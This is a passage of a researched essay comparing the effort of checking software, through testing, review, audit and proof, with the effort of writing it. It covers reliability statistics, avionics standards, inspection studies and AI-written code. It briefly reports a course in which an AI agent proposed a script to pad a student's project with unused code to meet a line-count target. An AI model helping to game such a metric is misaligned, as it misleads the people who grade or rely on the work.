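# The effort of establishing software correctness and security compared with writing the code

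## What does it mean to check software, and how is the effort compared with writing it?

Checking software means finding out whether it does what it should and keeps attackers out. Programmers run the program on sample inputs, colleagues read the code, outside specialists try to break in, and for a small number of programs people write mathematical proofs. Checking can take more effort than writing the code, and how much more depends largely on how certain the people who rely on the program want to be. The comparison matters more now that AI systems write a large share of new code, because this reduces the effort of writing but doesn't by itself reduce the effort of checking.

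### A transfer between two accounts

A bank's software might include a function that transfers money by subtracting an amount from the paying account's balance and adding it to the receiving account's. The function's *specification* is a statement, informal or mathematical, of what it must do. In this case, the specification might be that if the amount is positive and the paying account holds at least that much, the paying balance falls by the amount and the receiving balance rises by it; otherwise, nothing changes.

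Suppose the programmer compares the amount with the balance but forgets to check that the amount is positive. Alice then sends −100 dollars to Bob. Her balance is larger than −100, so the transfer goes ahead. Subtracting −100 adds 100 dollars to her account, and Bob loses the same sum. The missing check is a *defect*, a fault in the code or design that can make the software misbehave. It is also a *vulnerability*, because an attacker can exploit it. Many defects are not vulnerabilities. If the programmer had written "more than" where the specification has "at least", customers could never empty their accounts, but nobody would gain money.

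*Verification* means checking that software does what its specification says. It would expose Alice's trick, because the specification requires a positive amount and the code does not. But if whoever wrote the specification also forgot negative amounts, the code would match it and pass verification, and Bob would still lose his money. Catching that mistake requires *validation*, which means checking that the software and its specification do what users need. NASA's software handbook describes validation as a check that a project's documents define the right behaviours.

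*Assurance* is justified confidence that software has a stated property, such as "no transfer creates money". The term also covers the work that produces this confidence. Two banks could run identical code and only one of them have assurance, because only one has done the work to produce evidence that the code has the property.

### One failing input, or all of them

One input is enough to show that the transfer function has a defect: someone tries −100 and looks at the balances. The claim that the function has no defect covers every balance and every amount, and in a real bank it also covers two transfers that arrive at the same moment.

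In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long it would take to test every input to a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers in a computer at his university. There are $2^{54}$ such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, the complete test would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing could serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Modern hardware could finish his test in about seven months at a billion multiplications a second. It will not become fast enough to test the transfer function completely, because two balances and an amount of 64 bits each make $2^{192}$ combinations, a number with 58 digits.

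The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the rule has an exception when there are few enough possible inputs to test them all. For example, a function of two yes-or-no values has four possible inputs, so four tests prove it correct.

Size makes things worse in another way. If each component of a program is correct with probability $p$, Dijkstra reasoned, then a program of $N$ components is correct with a probability of something like

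$$P = p^N.$$

If a system has a thousand components and each is 99.9% likely to be right, the whole system has a 37% chance of being right. At 99% each, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. These figures assume that faults are independent, which they rarely are, but a level of confidence that is enough for one function is still far too low for a system.

Since sampling inputs cannot show that a program is correct, Dijkstra argued in the memo *EWD268* that a proof of correctness should depend on the program text alone. For the transfer function, a short argument of this kind is meant to cover every combination of inputs but fails in two cases. The argument is that the code takes $x$ from one balance and adds $x$ to another, so the total stays the same, whatever $x$ is. But if both account numbers are the same, and the code reads both balances before writing either, the account gains $x$. A very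 large balance can also overflow the 64 bits. Such cases are easy to miss when reasoning informally, so people who want certainty use a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

### From tested to proved

Evidence about software comes in rough grades. The lowest is *tested*, which means that someone has run the program on chosen inputs and compared the results with what the specification requires. Confidence about other inputs depends on the guess that similar inputs behave similarly, and on the tests being independent of the code. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that this independence disappears when an AI system writes both the code and the tests, because the user must then check whether the tests capture the intent. For example, an agent that overlooked negative amounts in the code will probably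 overlook them in the tests.

Such tests are still useful. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, planted small artificial bugs in code that AI agents had repaired. The agents' own tests caught 68% of them, while the tests already in the same files caught 46%. But the planted bugs were slips in the code, and a test that catches every slip can still be based on a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

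A change is *reviewed* when someone other than its author reads it before the project accepts it. A reader can notice a case that no test exercises, but a clean review shows only that one person saw nothing wrong. Software is *audited* when outside specialists search it for vulnerabilities, usually for a fixed time, and report what they found in that time. It is *certified* when an outside body has compared the product and its documentation with a published standard.

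*Proved*, the highest level, means that a proof covers all inputs. The proof means what it appears to mean only if the specification, the hardware model and the proof checker, together called the *trusted base*, are right. Certification can require much less. Klein and colleagues (2014) note in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that even the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, does not require a formal link between the code and the model of its design.

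A higher grade of checking does not always include the lower ones. A proof that the transfer function meets its specification is only verification. An auditor who asks what happens when the amount is negative is doing validation, and may find in a minute a flaw that the proof could not find because the specification has the same flaw.

### What counts as checking

The *effort ratio* puts a number on all this work:

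$$\text{effort ratio} = \frac{\text{effort spent checking}}{\text{effort spent designing and writing}}$$

The ratio of checking effort to writing effort depends heavily on which tasks count as checking and which as writing. In an invented example, a team builds a payment module of 5,000 lines around the transfer function. Designing and writing it take 10 person-months, a person-month being the work one person does in a month. Review and testing take 8. Before it can test anything, the team has to build a simulator of the bank's ledger, which takes 6. Repairing the defects found takes 4. Over the next two years the bank keeps changing the module, and the changes take 4 person-months to write and 12 to re-check.

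| What the team counts | Checking | Writing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review and testing, with repairs as writing | 8 | 14 | 0.6 |
| Review and testing, with repairs left out | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Review, testing and repairs | 12 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Review, testing, repairs and the simulator | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |
| All of these, plus two years of changes | 30 | 14 | 2.1 |

The ratio nearly quadruples across the rows, even though the same people work the same hours in each. Every row is a defensible way to count the work. Repairs arguably count as writing, since the programmers should have got the code right the first time. The simulator will also serve the next project, so counting all the work on it toward this one overstates the effort, but leaving it out omits work that all the testing depended on.

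Published figures are ambiguous in the same way. For seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, Klein and colleagues count about 20 person-years of proof work with general tools and libraries, or 11 without them. It is also easy to lose track of what a figure includes. The $362 per line that Klein and colleagues report covers the whole project, including tools. But Gernot Heiser, who helped build seL4, later gave the cost as under $400 per line in microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), and said that figure left out the tools. He compared it with an older, unproved kernel that cost a half to a third as much, and pointed out that the older kernel's figure omitted years of later bug-hunting.

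Effort figures most often leave out re-checking software after it changes, because that work comes after the project has reported its numbers. A ratio of checking to writing effort that stops at the first release therefore applies only to a program that never changes. On seL4, small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify, and one larger feature took about a person-year of renewed proof, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). The same work quotes a 1979 attack on formal verification by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who thought the need to re-verify changed programs was fatal on its own. They argued that a researcher might spend two or three years verifying a program if it would then stay the same, but programs keep changing. "Fatal" was too strong, since the seL4 team kept its proofs up to date for years.

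### Person-years, dollars and lines

People usually measure effort in *person-years*, each equal to twelve person-months. A year of a proof specialist's work counts the same as a year of a junior tester's. Measuring in money partly corrects for this through differences in wages, but inflation then affects the figures. To compare projects of different sizes, people divide the effort or cost by the number of lines of code.

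The line is an imprecise unit. *SLOC*, source lines of code, leaves out blank lines and comments, but a programmer can still write the balance check on one physical line or spread it over four, and it is a single logical statement either way. *Software Size Measurement* (Park, 1992) is a full technical report that sets out the choices in counting lines, including how to treat dead code that never runs. Softstar Systems, which sells a tool for the cost-estimation model COCOMO, counts only logical lines that the project staff wrote and the customer receives, so it excludes test code.

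QSM, another estimation firm, defends counting lines of code. It maintains that nothing else better answers the question "how much code?" and that consistent use matters more than the exact definition. QSM earns its money from such counts, but it is right about consistency. Most of the historical evidence on checking is reported per line or per thousand lines, and nobody can remeasure those projects in a better unit.

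Lines of proof are a less reliable measure than lines of code. Heiser calls the proof-to-code ratio meaningless in microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), using a sorting function as an example. A specification might require only that the output have the right length and be in ascending order, but a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy it. If the specification also requires every number in the output to occur in the input, a function that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 still satisfies it. The specification defines sorting correctly only when it also requires each number to occur equally often in both lists. Each added requirement lengthens the proof but leaves the code unchanged. A low ratio may therefore reflect either good tools or a weak specification, and readers can't tell which from the ratio alone.

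Heiser also cites a 2015 finding by Matichuk and colleagues that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement proved, so ratios from small and large systems are not comparable. The ratio can also change quickly within one project. The first version of *SafeJIT* (2026), a verified just-in-time compiler, had 45 lines of proof per line of C. After its developers added optimisations, the ratio rose to 75, or 64 without the lines that scripts had generated.

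### When a machine writes the lines

Lines of code used to reflect, very roughly, how much work people had done, but they don't when an AI agent writes the code. Softstar's rules exclude code from "applications generators", which there refers to an older kind of tool. Read strictly, however, the rules would give a program written entirely by agents a size of zero.

*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a university course that set a line count as a target. Eighteen pairs of students had a week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with AI agents. Three pairs reached the target, all by including generated code that their applications never used. In one project, all but 742 of the 137,733 lines were padding. A student on that project had asked the agent how to reach 100,000 lines, and the agent proposed a script to produce them. Because a grade was at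 stake, this is evidence about line counts as targets more than about ordinary AI-written code. Still, an agent can now pad a program from one prompt, which was tedious to do by hand.

Even without gaming, it is unclear whether machines write more or less code than people. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 pairs of functions, one human and one generated from the same description, and found the AI versions about half as long. The models were older, and they worked from a short description rather than inside an existing project, where special cases accumulate. For changes to existing projects, Goel and colleagues found that the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer on a standard set of Python repair tasks, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Most of the extra lines were therefore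 tests, which Softstar's rules would not count. Comments also distort the comparison, since *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found a higher share of them in AI-written files.

Meanwhile, writing code is taking less effort. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found a median AI cost of $0.92 to $2.71 per 100 lines that users kept, depending on how much they left to the agent. Users who left nearly everything to it needed about 11 minutes per 100 lines, not counting time spent before or after the session. These figures include a lot of waste, because only 59% of the code that agents produced survived into the finished work.

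At that pace, the 5,000 lines of the invented payment module would take about nine hours. That is a generous assumption for banking code, but suppose it holds, and that 4 of the original 10 person-months went into design and 6 into writing. If the agent does the writing, and review and testing still take 8 person-months, the ratio of checking to design and writing goes from 0.8 to 2. If the agent also does the design within those nine hours, the ratio passes 100. The ratio rises in both cases even though the checking is no more careful, so a team that wants to know whether AI tools have changed its checking has to look at the hours of checking per feature.

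## What share of a software budget goes to checking, and what can testing establish?

Published estimates of the share of effort spent on checking come mostly from experience and rarely from recorded hours. Fagan (1976) wrote in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* that removing errors often takes half of development cost, which would put the ratio of error removal to all other development effort at about 1. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) asked developers and researchers whether most time goes to removing errors. The 16 developers who answered mostly agreed, while the six researchers were undecided. The survey collected only 22 opinions, and "removing errors" could mean anything from an afternoon's debugging to a formal test campaign.

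### Aircraft software

In civil aviation, checking software can take more effort than all the other development work. Developers follow DO-178C, an international standard that assigns each piece of software a level based on how its failure could affect the aircraft, from A (catastrophe) to E (no effect). Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, count 71 assurance objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), a project meets these objectives by reviewing its requirements, design and code, testing the integrated software, and keeping records that trace every requirement through the project.

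*A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) cites an earlier estimate that Level C can add more than 150% to the cost of good consumer software. A $1 million program would then cost over $2.5 million. If all the extra money goes on assurance, that is 60% of the budget, not counting the testing the consumer version would have had anyway.

Low-level tests, which exercise each function separately, account for a large part of the cost. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) estimates, from its authors' experience, that writing, debugging and reviewing these tests takes two days per function. If the 5,000-line payment module from the previous section consisted of 25-line functions, tests for its 200 functions would take 400 working days, or about 20 person-months, twice the time the team spent designing and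 writing the module. The same paper mentions a general view that such tests are of fairly low value. Airbus has replaced them with proofs in some programs. It has published no figure of its own for the savings, but *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites industry surveys that put typical savings from this kind of change at 30–50%.

For Level A, *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a verification tool, repeats figures of $25 million or more for a complex system, 3 to 12 lines of code per engineer per day, and about $100 per line. The last two figures are consistent only near the top of the productivity range. At 3 lines a day, $100 a line means an engineer costs $300 a day, far too little for American aerospace. None of these avionics figures comes from a project that logged its hours by activity, so they support the claim that checking takes more than half the budget much better than they support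 any exact share.

It is also hard to say what this spending achieves. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) says that 22 years after DO-178B, the standard's previous version, came out, there was still no statistical evidence that it worked. Yet more than 22,000 certified jets were flying, and nobody had ascribed the loss of one in passenger service to a software failure. In accidents that did involve software, such as an Airbus A320's runway overrun at Warsaw, the code met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 followed the same pattern. These were failures of validation, which checks that the requirements themselves are right, but most of the effort under DO-178C goes into verification.

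### Do late fixes cost 10 to 100 times more?

The usual argument for checking early is that a defect gets more expensive to fix the longer it stays in the software. Fagan wrote that fixing errors at the design and coding stages costs 10 to 100 times less than fixing them in the last half of the process. He gave measurements for other claims in his paper but none for this one.

Menzies and colleagues looked for the data and found that nearly every citation led back to the American software engineer Barry Boehm, chiefly to his 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics*. Boehm's curve combined results from large 1970s projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, and the data points are not available for re-analysis. A 2004 NASA report listed nine "studies" in support of the effect. Only Boehm's used real project data, and five of the others were invented examples or pen-and-paper exercises.

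Some evidence suggests that defects cost more to fix later in a project. The NASA report's figures, from five projects, fit Boehm's curve. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that fixes after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones on large projects, though they supplied no raw data. Other records show a much smaller increase. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

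Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged their time by the minute. For each review, inspection or test, they divided the total time by the number of defects it removed. This counts the hours spent running tests as time spent on the defects found, which should make late defects appear to take longer to fix. Even so, fixes in later phases did not take consistently or substantially longer.

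These were small projects, with medians of 61 days and 4,200 lines of code. All of them used the Team Software Process, which requires developers to review and inspect their work before testing it. Two of the paper's authors work for the organization that promotes this method. The records also stop at delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that Boehm's curve rises a hundredfold before delivery, so a real effect should have been visible. But that curve is for large projects, and Boehm drew a flatter one for small projects. A small team fixing its own code before release can probably ignore the factor of 10 to 100. A high multiple is plausible for a large system already in use, because a fix may require new certification evidence and a patch for every customer, but it is poorly documented.

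### How much a clean run of tests proves

Dijkstra's rule that testing cannot show the absence of bugs leaves room for a weaker claim, that failures are rare. Suppose a program fails on a fraction $p$ of the inputs it meets in real use, and testers draw $n$ inputs at random from the same mix. If the outcomes are independent, the program passes every test with probability $(1-p)^n$. To be 99% confident that the failure probability is below $p$, the testers need enough clean tests that a program as bad as $p$ would pass them all at most 1% of the time. For a confidence of $1-a$,

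$$(1-p)^n \le a \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1/a)}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/a)}{p}.$$

At 99% confidence, $a$ is 0.01 and $\ln(1/a)$ is about 4.6. Showing that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, which a computer might run in an hour or so. Showing that the failure rate is below one per billion hours takes 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years.

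That second target comes from civil aviation, where catastrophic failures must be rarer than one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that meeting it still leaves about a 1 in 10 chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so the target doesn't seem too strict for one system among many on board. They thought it unreasonable that the rule they quote exempts software faults, but their results explain why regulators might want the exemption.

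In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) analyzed a stricter target of a 1 in a billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A sound statistical decision needs three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

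Faster testing helps only if the software handles inputs infrequently in use. A program that handles one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need 1.3 years of testing, but flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli also took a real program whose failure rate had dropped steadily over its first six bug fixes and extrapolated the trend. The program would reach the target failure rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

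Engineers make hardware very reliable by running several units side by side. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write the same program, then run all the versions and take a vote on their outputs. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independent versions would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain this partly by the fact that some inputs are hard for everyone. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could show that two versions almost never fail together, because it would take as long as testing one version to the same standard.

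Littlewood and Strigini reached the same wall by a Bayesian route, which starts from a prior belief about the software and updates it on the evidence. For an observer with no relevant beliefs at the start, the chance that a program which has run for $t_0$ hours without failure will run for another $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Longer debugging brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first. In one command-and-control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester has to restart the count of failure-free hours after each repair.

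Standards do not give settled guidance on how far to rely on testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding level, but states in another part that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Starting from something other than ignorance

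The half-million years assume that the tests are the only evidence. Strigini later helped to develop a way of using the rest. For simple software that careful people have analysed or proved, an assessor might think it fairly likely that there are no dangerous faults at all, in which case it will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, call this probability $P_p$. Suppose that, if faults are present, the program fails with probability $q$ on each demand, meaning each occasion on which it has to act. After $k$ clean demands, the chance of surviving $m$ more is

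$$\frac{P_p + (1-P_p)(1-q)^{k+m}}{P_p + (1-P_p)(1-q)^{k}}.$$

Nobody knows $q$, so the calculation uses the value that gives the lowest answer. A large $q$ would almost certainly have caused a failure during testing, and a tiny one would do little harm later, so the worst case lies in between. The table gives this result for a program that has passed 1,000 test demands, next to the result of Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior knowledge.

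| Demands still to come | No prior evidence | 50% chance of no faults | 90% chance of no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.9% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 51.6% | 90.5% |

For a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which may face 100 demands in its life, prior evidence and a feasible amount of testing together make a good case for its reliability. In the bottom row, the tests add almost nothing, so the result is roughly the assessor's initial estimate.

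The source of that number therefore matters a great deal. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) list acceptable grounds such as successful use elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process. The most obvious ground is a track record. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule by which $n$ successes in $n$ projects support a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ that the next will succeed, so eight faultless products would justify 90% confidence that the ninth is faultless. But nobody can be certain that the eight were faultless, as Strigini and Povyakalo admit, or that the ninth is similar enough to them.

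Rushby and colleagues think this reasoning explains how aircraft certification already works. A new type may make 1,000 test flights, while the A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2014. The test flights can't justify confidence in the type for its whole time in service, but they may justify it for a few aircraft over six months. If those months pass without failure, they count as evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. This is a persuasive account of what certifiers do. It also means that some of the evidence comes from early flights carrying passengers. In 2014, Rushby and colleagues were still proposing to ask certifiers what probabilities they would assign.

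Passing more tests does not always increase confidence in a program. In Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor is 75% sure that a program fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor allows some chance that test outcomes are linked, confidence rises at first and then falls as the program keeps passing, because a long run without failures can also be evidence that the tests were too easy or that failures were going unnoticed. If the assessor also allows some chance that the program has no faults, confidence does not fall this way, but it still has an upper limit. For a reactor protection system with a 70% prior chance of being fault-free and a 10% chance of linked outcomes, the paper's formula limits confidence to 87.5%, however many tests the system passes.

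Poor records can also lead to overconfidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. If the log records that the monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger, even a deliberately cautious reading of the log can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

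### Knowing the right answer

These calculations hold only if someone can recognise a wrong answer. Testers call the source of the right answer an *oracle*, and the difficulty of finding one the *oracle problem*. If a person needed a minute to work out each expected result, the 46,000 tests for a 1 in 10,000 claim would take about 770 hours, or nearly five person-months, which is more effort than running them.

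A second program can serve as the oracle. Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, found hundreds of bugs in the compilers GCC and LLVM by cross-checking compilers against one another. This method misses any mistake that all the compilers share, and sometimes there isn't a single right answer to compare with. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes such a case. The languages used to program how graphics chips draw have loose numerical precision by design, so one program may correctly produce slightly different images on different chips.

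His team turned to *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether related inputs give suitably related outputs. They rewrote a drawing program in ways that should not change its picture, ran both versions on the same chip, and looked for large differences. The same method works on databases. A tester can request the rows where a value is above 5, the rows where it is not, and the rows where the comparison has no answer because the value is missing. Together the three results must equal the whole table, and the tester can check that without knowing what any of them should contain.

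For the bank transfer in the previous section, an obvious relation is that the total amount of money stays the same. Checking this would expose the bug in which an account gains money by paying itself, but would miss Alice's transfer of −100 dollars, because Bob loses exactly what she gains. A rule that the payer's balance must never rise would catch that transfer. Donaldson calls such relations partial specifications, and like any specification, they can omit a rule that nobody thought of.

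*Fuzzing*, or testing with large numbers of random inputs, removes the work of inventing test cases. For crashes it also avoids the oracle problem, since a crash is a fault whatever the correct output was. It works on programs of millions of lines. Donaldson, who spent over a decade on formal methods, was won over by how readily it found bugs that developers then fixed. Combined with metamorphic checks, it found faults on every graphics chip and driver his team tried. One of these faults let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung phone.

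A fuzzer without such checks will miss a wrong answer that doesn't crash the program. Half of all signed 64-bit amounts are negative, so random inputs would trigger Alice's trick almost at once, but the program would keep running normally. Testers also cannot apply the formula for $n$ to a fuzzing campaign that finds no faults, because fuzzers generate more strange inputs than real users supply. Even a perfect sample of real use would provide little evidence of security. A fault that only one input in $2^{64}$ triggers will survive purely random testing and probably never affect an honest customer, but an attacker who has found it in the code needs to send only that input.

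## How many defects does human code review find, and how fast?

Someone reading the code might notice a rare fault that random testing would miss. But reading is slow, and readers miss many faults. How many they find depends on how fast they read, how tired they are and what they are looking for.

### Fagan's inspection, step by step

The *inspection* is a formal team review of code or design with assigned roles, preparation and recorded results. Fagan described how IBM used it in the 1970s. His team has four members: the program's designer, the programmer who coded it, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, who runs the meeting. For systems code, such as parts of an operating system, they start once the code compiles and work as follows:

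1. Each member studies the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour, with a checklist of common errors and a ranking of the types that recent inspections have found most often.
2. The team meets, and a reader paraphrases the code aloud at about 150 lines an hour, covering every branch at least once. When someone spots an error, the moderator records its type and severity, and the reader moves on. Nobody looks for a solution, because Fagan thought that a team works best with one objective at a time.
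3. The programmer repairs the errors, which takes about 16 hours per 1,000 lines.
4. The moderator checks the repairs. If they changed more than 5% of the code, the team inspects all of it again.

With four people, the first two steps cost

$$4 \times \left(\frac{1000}{125} + \frac{1000}{150}\right) \approx 59$$

person-hours per 1,000 lines. For the invented 5,000-line payment module, that comes to 293 hours, a little under two person-months, against the ten that the team spent on design and writing. Business software can go much faster. When the insurer Aetna inspected a program written in COBOL, its staff prepared at 709 lines an hour and inspected at 539. Four people at those rates would need only 13 hours per 1,000 lines.

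The Aetna program is also the source of the well-known claim that inspections find 82% of errors. It was a small program, with 4,439 statements and two programmers. Inspections of its design and code found 38 errors per 1,000 statements, later testing found 8 more, and six months of use turned up none. The 82% figure combines both inspections, one of which took place before the code was written. On a piece of IBM systems software, design and code inspections together found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development. Fagan gave no separate detection rate for code inspection and noted only that it must be lower.

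He also argued that inspections save more time than they take. In part of a large operating system, he estimated that inspecting the code saved a net 51 programmer-hours per 1,000 lines, because programmers spent less time on repairs later. Inspecting the design saved 94 hours. A third inspection, after the programmers had tested their own modules, took 20 hours more than it saved. He was the method's chief advocate, and he warned that these estimates would not hold everywhere. If they are roughly right, a project that drops inspections to save effort will end up with more work.

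### Two reviewers or four

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory adopted Fagan's method in 1987. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) covers 203 of the laboratory's inspections. Only 34 were of source code, and the rest were of requirements, designs and test plans. On average, five people spent a total of 28 staff-hours on 35 pages and found 4 major and 13 minor defects. That is 1.1 staff-hours to find each defect and 0.5 to fix it. A then-recent project at the laboratory had needed 5 to 17 hours to fix each defect found in formal testing.

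The comparison makes inspection's advantage over testing look much larger than it is. Three-quarters of the defects were minor, and many were only unclear wording, which a test would never reveal. If all the time is counted against the major defects, the ones that would make the system fail or miss a requirement, each took about 6.6 hours to find and fix. Inspection is probably still faster, because the testing figure leaves out the time spent finding the defect. Kelly and colleagues also excluded eleven inspections that had broken the method's basic rules, so the figures cover only inspections done properly.

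The laboratory's inspectors found far more defects per page in early documents than in code. The curve that Kelly and colleagues fitted to the data gives about 1.7 for requirements and 0.3 for source code. This is somewhat encouraging for aviation, where the fatal mistakes have tended to be in the requirements.

Figures like these can't show which features of an inspection matter, because the teams decided for themselves how to run it. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) instead chose the team size (one, two or four people) and the number of teams (one or two) at random for each inspection. Professional developers at Lucent, the telephone equipment maker, carried out 88 inspections over 18 months on a compiler they were building.

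Two reviewers found as many defects per 1,000 lines as four did, and splitting four reviewers into two teams of two made no difference. A single reviewer found fewer, and the researchers stopped using single reviewers early because it put the product at risk. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, single reviewers also found only about a third as many defects per page as inspection teams, though on different code.

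Surprisingly, four reviewers did no better than two. In the typical inspection, no two reviewers found the same defect while preparing, so each extra reviewer should have added something. Porter and colleagues suspected that larger teams dismissed more of the issues their members brought to the meeting, perhaps including real defects. The experiment included only 13 four-person inspections, so it may have missed a modest advantage, although the researchers' simulations suggested that such small samples would be enough.

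The lack of overlap also made it impossible to estimate what share of the defects the inspections found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In the same way, if one reviewer finds $n_1$ defects, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

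If one reviewer finds 6 defects and another finds 5, with 3 in common, together they have probably found most of about 10. The formula gives no answer when the reviewers have no defects in common ($m = 0$). That may mean that many defects remain, or that each reviewer notices different kinds.

The median inspection at Lucent took 22 person-hours per 1,000 lines before repairs. It took 21 working days from the author's request to the last repair, mostly because people had other work and meetings were hard to schedule. Each release of a large Lucent telephone switch needed about 1,500 inspections, so the delays could matter as much as the person-hours.

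### How fast, and for how long

Most organisations have replaced inspections with code review, usually done on screen and without a meeting. Smart Bear, which sold the review tool Cisco used, measured the speed of code review at Cisco, where 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to a conferencing product for ten months. The study covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code, and Smart Bear summarised it in *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* (AgileConnection, 2006).

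Smart Bear advised reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It thought a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour is probably not looking at the code at all. Ganssle (2006), an outside engineer who reviewed the full study in *Code Inspection Book*, reported the best results at about 300 lines an hour or less.

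At the recommended speeds, code review costs much less than inspection.

| Setting | People | Person-hours per 1,000 lines, before repairs |
|---|---|---|
| IBM systems code, Fagan's rates | 4 | 59 |
| Lucent C++ code, median | 1 to 4 reviewers and the author | 22 |
| Aetna COBOL program, Fagan's rates | 4 | 13 |
| Cisco, recommended speed | 1 reviewer | 2 to 3 |

One reviewer working at 300 lines an hour would need about 17 hours for the payment module, in at least 13 sittings of up to 400 lines. Those 17 hours are about 1% of the ten person-months the team spent on design and writing. But an AI agent could write the same module in about nine hours of a user's time, and a single careful reading would then take nearly twice as long.

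The evidence for the Cisco limits is weaker than their precision suggests. Smart Bear measured reviewers' effectiveness by the defects they found per 1,000 lines, which dropped sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines. Smart Bear did not assign review sizes at random, so the drop could reflect tired or hurried reviewers, or large changes that consist mostly of routine code with fewer defects to find. The average review at Cisco covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum.

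The one-hour limit also doesn't follow from the limits of 400 lines per review and 400 lines an hour, although AgileConnection derives it from them. Someone who reviews 400 lines at 200 an hour stays within both limits and takes two hours. There is better evidence for a time limit elsewhere. Fagan found that most teams' detection rate fell after two hours and recovered after a period of different work, so he allowed at most two two-hour sessions a day. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory kept the two-hour limit, and its teams found fewer defects per page when they had more pages to cover in one meeting. Long sessions and big batches seem to make reviews less effective, but whether the limit should be one hour or two is less certain.

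In about 15% of the reviews at Cisco, the code's author had written notes to guide the reviewers, who found hardly any defects. Explaining the code might have led authors to discover their own mistakes first, or the notes might have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often disagreed with the notes and looked at other parts of the code. This is reasonable evidence that the reviewers were paying attention, but it doesn't show that the authors had already found and fixed the defects.

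### What everyday review is for

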